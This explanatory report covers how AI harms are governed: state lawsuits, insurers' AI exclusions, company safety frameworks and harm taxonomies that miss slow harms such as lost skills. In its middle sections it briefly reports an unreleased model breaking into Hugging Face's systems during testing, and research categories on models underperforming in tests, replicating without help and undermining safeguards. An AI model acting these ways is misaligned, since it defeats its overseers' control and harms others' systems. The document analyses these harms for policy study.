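A state attorney general can sue without finding a victim willing to go to court. Consumer protection statutes generally allow the state to seek a penalty for each deceptive act, often without proving that any customer lost money. If the shopping assistant's maker advertised impartial advice while favouring sellers who paid commission, an attorney general could sue even though no single shopper would.

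Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims that harmful products were safe, with a further charge over children's data. The states' examples are mostly about violence, suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice, but they also include poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Damage to critical thinking is slow, and almost nobody could sue over it alone. The states cite it as one more reason why the safety claims were false, so they could win without a court having measured it. A company could also avoid some future suits of this kind by promising less about safety.

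States can also sue under the older doctrine of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with a right that the public holds in common, such as the use of a road or a clean river. The claim concerns a shared injury, so the state doesn't have to trace each person's loss to one defendant. A data centre's draining of wells would fit the traditional idea fairly closely, but illustrators' loss of income would not, because the public has no common right to a healthy market for drawings.

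Mississippi sued tobacco companies in 1994, partly for nuisance, and other states followed. In 1998, before courts had ruled on most of the states' legal theories, the companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement restricted marketing to young people, opened up internal documents and paid for a foundation to discourage smoking. It therefore created lasting duties, data and a budget for reducing smoking, although states spent much of the money on other things.

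Nuisance claims over opioids have had mixed results. Companies agreed to pay more than $50 billion to settle claims by state and local governments, many of them for nuisance. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product.

Social media companies defended themselves successfully for years. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) still reported that plaintiffs had had "little success challenging technology companies in court". But in March 2026, plaintiffs won verdicts in New Mexico and California over harm to minors (Bloomberg Law, *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay states up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram (Law360, *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*). It settled during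 a trial over whether it had hidden or played down the harm, which is closer to the issue in the new case against OpenAI than to the issue in a nuisance case.

Critics object that nuisance suits let judges and state lawyers set policy for an entire industry and give companies little warning about which lawful conduct will later count as wrong. The objection has some force for AI, because "interference with a public right" could describe almost any social change that people dislike. Attorneys general also choose their cases, often with elections in mind. Child safety is popular in both parties, but an official who sued over AI's effect on radiologists' skills would first have to explain the problem to the public.

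### Insurers and the exclusion of AI

An insurer that covers a company's legal liability has money, records of past claims and some power over its customers, since it can raise the price of cover or refuse it. American fire insurers used this power from the 1890s, when they backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment. Liability insurers could influence AI in a similar way, but some are excluding it from their policies.

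Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no current plans to apply them. Insurers worry about correlated losses. They can pay for one hospital's mistake, but a fault in a widely used model might bring thousands of claims in the same month.

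Exclusions may make a company more careful, because it will have to pay for its own mistakes. But the insurer then does not collect claims or inspect the product, and a small company may be unable to compensate the people it harms. Specialist insurers have begun to sell separate AI cover, in some cases only after testing the customer's system.

Even generous liability insurance would follow the courts' categories, because it pays only when a policyholder is, or may be, legally liable. The illustrators and the radiologists' unharmed patients have no claim for an insurer to pay, so insurers don't record their losses or account for them in prices.

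### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make causation easier to prove. It would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output unless the defendant proved otherwise. If a hiring program had rejected a job applicant because of her sex, she would still have needed a claim under national law, but she could have obtained evidence more easily.

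The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Opponents had argued that the proposal duplicated the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The two do overlap, since the newer directive covers software, has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, and treats medically recognised damage to psychological health as an injury. A European family in the Raines' position may benefit from it. But it covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. According to its preamble, purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability, so the rejected applicant and the illustrators must rely on whatever their national law provides.

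## Harm categories set by AI companies

AI companies decide what their models will refuse to do and which dangers would stop a release, usually before any court or regulator is involved. They record these decisions in two kinds of document. Usage policies list what customers may not do with a product, and resemble the rules social media companies wrote for posts. Frontier safety frameworks cover a few severe dangers and set out what the company will do when a model becomes capable of causing them.

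### From moderation rules to benchmarks

Social media companies needed rules that thousands of moderators could apply to one post at a time. The internal guidelines Facebook published in 2018 covered violence, hate speech, nudity, bullying and self-harm, among other subjects. Companies that sold access to language models also had to judge one request or reply at a time, and they used many of the same headings. The moderation tool OpenAI released for developers in 2022 sorted text into hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

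The companies also wrote acceptable-use policies, which are contract terms that forbid customers to use a model for listed purposes. In a 2024 survey, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Kevin Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions across 30 developers. These policies hold the customer responsible, much as American drink-driving law held the motorist responsible in Gusfield's account. That approach fits a swindler who copies voices, but a customer who orders a birthday card from an image generator breaks no rule, so the policies don't cover the illustrators' loss.

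*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (AIR 2024), by Yi Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, compared 16 companies' policies with eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China. The comparison produced 314 risk categories in four groups: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. One heading is the disempowerment of workers, so official policies do cover labour to some extent.

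A companion benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, treats the category more narrowly. It turns the categories into 5,694 prompts and measures how often a model refuses them. A model does well on the workers' heading if it refuses, for example, to help a manager spy on staff. Its score does not reflect how many workers its ordinary, permitted use has replaced.

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark described earlier, has a shorter list. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has twelve hazards:

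- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation;
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm;
- hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property;
- sexual content and specialised advice, such as unqualified medical advice.

Meta trained a version of Llama Guard, a program that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on a closely related MLCommons list. Developers can therefore use nearly the same categories to grade a model and to block its replies. Dangerous medical advice falls under "specialised advice", but no category covers correct advice that a doctor gradually comes to depend on, because there is nothing wrong with the reply itself.

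### Frameworks for severe dangers

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version that December, and Google published one in May 2024. A framework typically names a danger, describes how capable a model would have to be to pose it, and sets out the safeguards the company would then need.

These lists can greatly disrupt the work of the companies that write them. In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on a new model, Astra, because it might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattack, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also put about two weeks of training on hold. New monitoring for its most capable models increased the computing they needed by roughly 20%.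 Under the framework, a finding that Astra would cause illustrators to lose their jobs or doctors to lose their skills would not have triggered any of these measures.

The framework is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, but it was still applying the April 2025 version on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its entries from 7 October to 9 November.

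OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under this version: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. To be tracked, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
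- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could reach the scale just given.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

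### The criteria applied to a gradual loss of skill

Suppose the radiologists from the earlier example use a frontier model to read scans. There is a plausible causal path to harm, because they get less practice, and when the model fails on a new type of scanner some years later, they miss tumours they would once have caught.

The harm could also be severe enough to meet OpenAI's definition. In an invented example, doctors in a large country read 100 million scans a year, and their lost skill leads to one avoidable death for every 50,000 scans, or 2,000 deaths a year. The definition has no time limit and doesn't require a single incident, so slow harms can qualify if they are large enough.

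OpenAI's "net new" criterion is harder to apply to the loss of skills. Pilots were losing manual flying skills to autopilots long before 2021, and radiologists already had software that marked suspicious areas. But a single model that weakened the skills of doctors, lawyers and engineers at once might be new in scale, and scale can count under OpenAI's wording.

Doctors' loss of skill fails OpenAI's measurability criterion as written, because the criterion asks for tests of the model and the decline happens in the doctors. A better score on reading scans could mean more harm or less, since a more accurate model encourages doctors to rely on it but also makes fewer errors for them to catch. Researchers could measure the decline directly by testing doctors without the software every year, but that wouldn't be a capability evaluation.

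OpenAI has been more flexible about measurement in its thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the "critical" level is that, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024. Both thresholds depend on how using the model changes people's work. If OpenAI can track how much faster its researchers become, someone could in principle track how much worse radiologists become at their work, although OpenAI has much easier access to its own researchers.

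The last criterion most clearly excludes loss of skill. Nobody feels the harm at once, and hospitals can still remedy it by making doctors practise. After twenty years it might become impossible to remedy, because the doctors who could teach the skill would have retired. The risk would meet the criterion only then, when the easiest remedy was no longer available.

So two of the five criteria exclude a gradual loss of skill, and a third may. The framework has a second tier, "research categories", for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to study these further and to work on ways of measuring them. The five research categories are acting autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Loss of skill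 could have been included as a harm that needs better measurement, but all five categories concern weapons or a model that evades control.

### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI (2023) originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons and autonomy, and gave it four levels. A model at the medium level could write something as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece. At the high level it would match a "country-wide change agent", and at the critical level it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored above medium on any tracked risk after safeguards.

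The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework dropped persuasion as a category. OpenAI wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet its criteria, without saying which ones. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This is accurate about the new list, but OpenAI had not said that the danger was small.

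This looks like disowning in Gusfield's sense, since OpenAI acknowledged a harm and placed much of the responsibility elsewhere. But there is a reasonable case for dividing the work, because one developer cannot write election law or teach people to recognise propaganda. OpenAI also kept some of the work, continuing to ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigate influence operations, and study how persuasive its models are. It helped run C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording where a picture or video came from, and supported state bills on the subject.

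*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that other parts of OpenAI and society at large should deal with persuasion at the medium level, but argues that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook" for the higher levels. This distinction seems right, because schools and newspapers have long experience of ordinary propaganda but none of a model that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. The developer would be the first to know that such a model existed and could choose not to release it. Labels on pictures would also do little against persuasion in a private conversation, where the user already knows the words come from an AI.

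By the four-part test, OpenAI kept data and a budget for persuasion but gave up a duty. Until April 2025, a high persuasion score would have blocked a release under the company's published rules. After that, no score on persuasion alone would block one. OpenAI also chose not to make persuasion a research category, although that tier was designed for dangers that need more study. Leaving everyday propaganda to others was a fair division of labour, but for levels of persuasion that only a developer could prevent, the change was closer to disowning the harm.

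Anthropic's treatment of a similar problem suggests that OpenAI had another option. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that no single company can keep catastrophic risk low if its competitors don't act, and in February 2026 the company stopped promising to meet its strictest standards alone. But it kept its capability thresholds and publishes a risk report every three to six months. A company can therefore keep a problem on its list while admitting that it can't solve it alone, though critics could fairly reply that Anthropic also weakened its promise.

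### OpenAI's second framework

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published policies thirteen months later, this time because of the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, so the company now has two lists of severe risks with different definitions.

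OpenAI's newer framework uses the Code's four risk types, including harmful manipulation. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. This follows California's threshold, except that the state also counts serious injuries. The word "includes" leaves room for other severe harms, but OpenAI limits the current categories to the Code's four risk types.

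The legal threshold for financial damage is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework, but it applies only to damage from a single incident, a limit the Preparedness Framework's definition does not have. Suppose the shopping assistant from the earlier example cost 100 million users $2,000 each over several years. The $200 billion total would meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, but the framework would still not track it because consumer advice is not one of its three tracked capabilities. Under the newer framework, the loss would be 200 times the threshold but would not qualify because it did not come from one incident.

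The newer framework also contains little about how OpenAI would assess manipulation. OpenAI sets three capability tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks but is still developing a method for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release often deals with manipulation better than testing before release. When the category returned as a legal requirement, it had less detail than OpenAI's voluntary 2023 version, which set out four levels of persuasion.

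OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for influence operations. A propaganda campaign may consist of posts that look harmless one at a time, and investigators can find it by connecting accounts. But monitoring starts after the public is exposed, and it is less useful when there is no campaign to find. OpenAI's examples are coordinated campaigns such as influence operations and election interference. If users return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, they could slowly become more dependent on its opinions without any coordination between them.

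Companies and legislators have borrowed from each other. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. For Europe, this description fits the Code better than the Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, before any of these frameworks existed. Companies chose a few severe dangers, legislators and drafters wrote similar lists, and OpenAI then wrote a new framework to comply with them. The agreement between these lists is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they contain the right harms. Legislators and drafters can also add a danger that a company has dropped, as the Code did with manipulation.

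### Manipulation at Google and Anthropic

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own (Google DeepMind 2025). The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets one "exploratory" level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm.

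Google DeepMind has also tried to measure manipulation before it becomes a crisis. In a study described by Google DeepMind (2026), researchers recorded people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to use no AI, an AI with explicit steering, or an AI without it. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and tested whether behaviour had changed. They wanted to learn how well a model manipulates people and how likely it is to try. Such an experiment can't show how a million of these conversations would affect an election, but it makes OpenAI's reluctance to test models in advance harder to justify.

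Google treats the slowness of manipulation as a reason for weaker security against model theft. In its framework, Google recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. For manipulation, it argues that the "lower velocity" of the harm and the possibility of social defences count against security measures that would greatly slow innovation. That is sensible if people notice the harm and respond in time. The argument has made little practical difference so far, because Google recommends the same security level for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattack.

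In April 2026 Google introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but less than severe. It has set these levels for weapons and misaligned models but not yet for cyberattacks or manipulation, though it may add more. A model that manipulated people on a moderate scale would therefore not reach any level in the framework. Still, the new tier shows that a company can attach lighter duties to lesser harms.

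Google also classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm. OpenAI similarly plans safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. The shopping assistant involves neither, because it did what its maker intended, and the radiologists' software also works as intended. A framework built around attackers and misaligned models has no obvious place for a legitimate product that harms people through ordinary use, which is a version of Khlaaf's objection to borrowing from computer security.

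Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None of the four covers manipulation by itself, though evidence that models don't tend to manipulate users can help show that they are not misaligned. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the legal definitions to separate compliance documents. Its risk reports must explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, which gives outsiders some basis for questioning an omission.

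| Framework | Scale of harm | Dangers covered | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Removed |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control | Listed without tiers |
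| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | "Severe", with some levels for "significant" harm | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | One exploratory level |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Existential threats, destabilised global systems | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | No separate threshold |

### The reasons for a high bar

OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many less severe harms. Anthropic similarly wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

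The argument is convincing where the remedy is to halt development or add a fifth to the cost of computing. A company that applied such remedies to every harm in AIR 2024 would never release anything, and its staff might spend so long on minor findings that they missed a major one. But the argument doesn't explain why lesser harms should have no published thresholds. Companies could promise a milder response, such as a yearly study or a change to the product, when a slow harm passed a set level.

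AI companies also do substantial work on harms outside their frameworks. In October 2026 alone, OpenAI's safety page listed work to disrupt "false front" operations that used AI, an update to the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), and new protections for teenagers. OpenAI now routinely tests for emotional reliance, and Anthropic has studied conversations in which users may be handing over too much of their judgement. Companies can change a product because of this work, and they can ban customers who break their usage policies.

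The main thing it lacks is an advance commitment about which result would delay a release. If a study found that doctors who used a model for a year had become worse at diagnosis, the company could redesign the product, publish the finding or do nothing, and none of these would breach its safety framework. OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework is an opportunity to change that, but Astra's hacking ability and the break-in at Hugging Face prompted the rewrite.

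## Why lists of AI harms leave the same ones out

Researchers have named slow, diffuse and unpriced harms many times, and the largest catalogue of AI risks has several headings for them, so it is false to say simply that taxonomies miss them. These harms appear much less often in laws, company policies and records of what AI systems have done.

### Harms that broad lists already name

*The AI risk repository* combines existing classifications of AI risks. Its compilers, led by researchers at MIT, searched for documents that classify the risks of AI in general and kept 43 of more than 17,000 candidates. By March 2025, expert recommendations had raised the number to 65. The compilers extracted 1,612 risks from these documents, staying close to each author's wording.

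They sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, a method that starts from an existing list. They chose Weidinger's taxonomy, tried to place the risks in it, and changed its categories to accommodate risks that didn't fit, such as security flaws in AI systems and races between developers. They ended with 24 types of risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), a fourth version in December 2025 added nine documents and brought the total to more than 1,700 risks.

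Of the 65 documents, 41% mention the centralisation of power and unfair sharing of benefits, 38% environmental harm, 35% the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, and 33% the loss of human agency and autonomy. More mention discrimination (63%) or cyberattacks and weapons (57%). But the average document covers only eight of the 24 types of harm, or a third, so the first four appear about as often as a typical one. Socioeconomic and environmental harms as a group appear in 76% of the documents, more than any other group.

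In these figures, a document counts as mentioning a harm whether it gives the harm a sentence or a chapter. The compilers also excluded specialist documents about a single sector, such as health care. The illustrators' case fits easily under the devaluation of human effort. The radiologists' case could go under overreliance or under lost agency, whose description mentions people "becoming cognitively enfeebled". But a list of harms specific to radiology would not have qualified as a source.

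### What governance documents cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, has also worked with CSET to measure how well official documents cover the same 24 types of risk (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). A language model rated about 1,000 documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, bills, standards and similar texts, on their coverage of each risk. The current results use the archive as of 23 March 2026.

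The table lists the five risks covered by the most documents and the five covered by the fewest, along with the share of the repository's sources that mention each. It also includes loss of agency, which is in neither group.

| Type of risk | Share of the repository's 65 sources | Place among governance documents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 59% | Top five |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | Top five |
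| Power centralisation | 41% | Bottom five |
| Environmental harm | 38% | Bottom five |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 37% | Top five |
| Economic and cultural devaluation | 35% | Bottom five |
| Loss of agency and autonomy | 33% | Neither |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | Top five |
| Governance failure | 30% | Top five |
| Harms from AI systems interacting | 5% | Bottom five |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 3% | Bottom five |

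Researchers write about environmental harm as often as they write about security flaws in AI systems, but the two are at opposite ends of the governance ranking. The risks in the last two rows are different because hardly anyone lists them. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put environmental harm and power centralisation among the five risks most likely to prove catastrophic despite precautions, so low stakes alone don't explain the low governance rankings.

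A collection of European statutes might produce a different ranking, because most of these documents are American, federal and in English, and many are proposals that may never become law. The language model also tends to classify a document as covering a risk when the text contains general language about governance, which probably helps explain why governance failure ranks so high. This error is less likely to explain the lowest rankings, because it adds coverage rather than removing it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is still validating the classifications and calls the patterns indicative.

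In a smaller exercise with a human reader, Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 instruments, including the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and several company policies, against 29 risks. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a mention without working provisions, 2 specific provisions, and 3 provisions with enforcement. The 609 scores averaged 0.64. Risks of alignment and control averaged 1.04, and economic and systemic risks averaged 0.30. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on the first group and 0.3 on the second. Eleven subjects scored near zero across all 21 instruments, including safeguards against "capability atrophy", a term that would cover the radiologists' decline.

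This was a forum post, and the scores are Franklin's own, although Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind them. The low mean is not very informative, because a policy about weapons will score zero on most of the 29 subjects. Franklin also chose instruments partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, which favours alignment. The gap between the two groups is more informative, and the larger map showed a similar result using a different method.

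### Lists copied from earlier lists

Copying is easiest to see among developers. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 461,000 model cards, the pages on which developers describe the models they publish on Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. About 53,000 sections still contained only the template text that asks the developer to fill in the risks. Removing the duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks, under 2% of which were socioeconomic or environmental.

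Developers copy a great deal, but copying did not create the gap, which is just as wide among the risks they wrote themselves. Copying can also keep a harm on later lists. Weidinger's taxonomy included environmental damage and harm to creative trades, and the repository that borrowed its categories includes both.

Copied lists also seem to confirm one another. A 2025 study of 499 AI incidents took its first set of harm categories from two earlier taxonomies, one of them by Weidinger's group. The repository's compilers, who had also started from Weidinger, then added that study to their sources. Anyone who counts all three as naming environmental harm is partly counting one decision three times. A harm that the first list missed can likewise stay missing for years without any later author deciding to leave it out. The repository's compilers acknowledge that they may have missed risks that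 their sources missed.

### The incident as the unit of counting

That study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), took its cases from two public databases. Both define an incident as a single event, and one also requires the event to be sudden. Two researchers read each report and recorded up to two harms.

Li and colleagues found 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft and 95 of political manipulation, but only one case each of job loss, overreliance, pollution and excessive energy use. They write that harms that build up over time "are unlikely to surface in these databases", and they do not take the low counts to mean that such harms are rare.

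If a company trains an image generator on the illustrators' pictures without permission, someone may report it, and it becomes one of the study's 69 cases of lost intellectual property or similar rights. Li and colleagues recognised that such copying may devalue artists over time, but chose not to speculate about this when labelling cases. The record therefore includes the copying but not the illustrators' three years of falling income.

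*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) drew on the larger of the two databases, the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,200 incidents. The paper also lists harms that fall outside such a database because they rarely occur as separate events, such as AI's energy consumption, the effect of overreliance on AI on education, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

A slow harm can still be included under this rule when a dated event illustrates it. Li and colleagues, for example, labelled 19 incidents as a loss of creativity or critical thinking. The databases also rely heavily on journalists, who prefer to report on a deepfake of a politician than on a gradual change in how students write, so it is hard to separate the effect of the definition from the effect of news coverage.

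### The search for a party at fault

In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a system malfunctions or a person misuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third category, structural risk, for harms that arise because a technology changes the situation in which people act.

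Suppose a news site starts publishing AI-written stories within minutes of an event, and its competitors lay off their fact-checkers to keep up. Errors increase at every site. But no program has malfunctioned and each editor has made an ordinary business decision, so an analyst who looks for an accident or an abuser will find neither.

Such cases are hard to enter in incident records. Hoffmann counts damage as an AI harm only if it is directly linked to a system's behaviour. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker classifies incidents by alleged developer, among other things, and it is unclear which developer that would be for the news sites.

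The repository allows a partial test, because its compilers recorded whether each source attributed a risk to a human or an AI system, and whether it presented the outcome as intended. They coded 75% of the entries on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as deliberate human action. For loss of agency and autonomy, they coded 32% as "other" on both questions, the highest share for any of the 24 types. We would expect this pattern if Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right.

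Economic devaluation fits the argument less well. Only 13% of those entries went under "other" twice, and 37% attribute the harm to deliberate human decisions. People who write about the illustrators evidently think someone is responsible, presumably the companies that built the generators and the clients who switched to them. The difficulty is that there are thousands of these companies and clients. Some incident analysts also don't require fault. Hoffmann's category "integration harm" covers unintended damage from using a system in a particular setting. It could include damage from software that works as designed, if someone can trace the damage to that software.

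### Severity judged one event at a time

In the earlier invented example, radiologists' lost skill caused 2,000 avoidable deaths a year. Each death would result from a separate missed tumour, in a different hospital, and would have a severity of one. A list that ranks events by severity would put all 2,000 below a crash that killed three people. California's single-incident clause has the same effect in law, and the MIT tracker rates the severity of each reported incident separately.

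Li and colleagues used a related rule in their study of 499 incidents. When a case involved more than two harms, they kept only the two most severe. If a magazine replaced its freelance writers with a chatbot that then falsely accused a councillor of theft, the coders might record the defamation and the readers' false belief but drop the writers' lost work. However, they judged severity partly by how many people a harm affected, so a harm to society as a whole could outrank one to an individual. The published counts don't show which harms were dropped, so the rule may have removed many slow harms or hardly any.

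### A preference for what is easy to test

People who write lists tend to include harms that they know how to test for. For example, OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger require a test of the model's capability. The developers Rao and colleagues studied wrote mostly about technical failures (37% of their risks) and about discrimination and toxic content (44%), for which standard tests exist. Some entries were extremely precise, such as a warning that a model struggled with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and another that a model was biased "toward anime female characters".

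A harm can be easy to measure and still be left out. Data centres' electricity use is metered, yet environmental harm is in the bottom five of the governance ranking. Inclusion may depend on whether the list's author can measure the harm with tools they already have. A developer can test a model in an afternoon, but testing a hospital's radiologists would require the hospital's cooperation and several years. Franklin gives a similar explanation for the matrix, arguing that governance documents concentrate on risks that suit existing tools such as safety evaluations, red-teaming and disclosure rules. The pattern is consistent with this, but neither Franklin nor Rao and colleagues tested whether a harm enters more lists once an easy test for it exists.

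### One category for each harm, and one for the rest

The repository's compilers put each risk in the single most relevant category. A warning that students will let chatbots write their essays could count as overreliance, lost agency or the devaluation of human effort. If three authors word this warning slightly differently, it may end up in three categories and look minor in each. Overreliance makes up 4% of the repository's risks and lost agency 3%, and together they would rank close to the largest categories. Splitting a warning this way can distort a count of risks, but it doesn't explain the ranking of governance documents, because one document could score well on several risks.

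Some harms fit none of the categories. *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's study of classification systems such as the international list of diseases, examines residual categories, with labels such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". A clerk who has to file every case needs these categories for the ones that fit nowhere else. But a total for "other" does not show what the cases have in common. If forty of them are early reports of the same new problem, someone has to reopen the files to find out.

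AI lists have residual categories too. Karnofsky's "other risks", which included lost jobs, is one, and the double "other" for a third of the entries on lost autonomy works similarly. Leaving out the residual category does not solve the problem. When Rao and colleagues sorted developers' risks with a version of Weidinger's taxonomy that had no heading for technical failures, many of those failures ended up under "representation and toxicity", which grew to more than 62% of the total. This hid the technical failures and made representation and toxicity look like a larger problem than it was.

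### What developers, journalists and Reddit users notice

Rao and colleagues compared three records by sorting their entries into the same categories: the risks in developers' model cards, the 967 risks that the repository held at the time, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used a language model for most of the sorting, and its categories matched the researchers' for 84% of a sample of 50 risks from the model cards.

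| Type of harm | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents | Developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 18% | 4% | Under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 7% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Malicious use | 17% | 22% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' interest in social and environmental harm as forward-looking, since such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They may be right, but a sceptic could read the same figures as evidence that researchers exaggerate these harms. The incident record cannot settle the question, because it would contain few slow harms even if they were common. It is better evidence on fraud and misinformation, which happen on particular days and which both groups of experts seem to underrate.

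People who use AI describe a different set of harms. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then extracted short descriptions of the harms, merged similar ones, and organised them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions, without starting from an expert list.

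One subdivision, grief over AI companions that a company had withdrawn or changed, accounted for about 8,500 posts, or 1.5%. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. Rowe and colleagues found no equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. This is the best evidence in these studies that lists copied from expert lists can miss a harm entirely, and that a different kind of source can reveal it.

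The Reddit taxonomy also has gaps. It fully covers 13 of the repository's 24 types of risk, partly covers eight and omits three, including power centralisation and the welfare of AI systems. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the person posting. The method also favoured common complaints, because the model built the final categories from the 20,000 most frequent of 43,000 descriptions. Some societal harms appeared in the posts but were too rare to get their own heading. User frustration was the most frequent category, with 45% of posts.

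This source covers the illustrators well, with headings for lost livelihoods and for the imitation of artists' styles. It leaves out the radiologists' patients, because people don't post about a decline they cannot detect. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general population. In a check, about three in ten of the posts the model selected did not describe an AI harm.

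### Which explanations the data support

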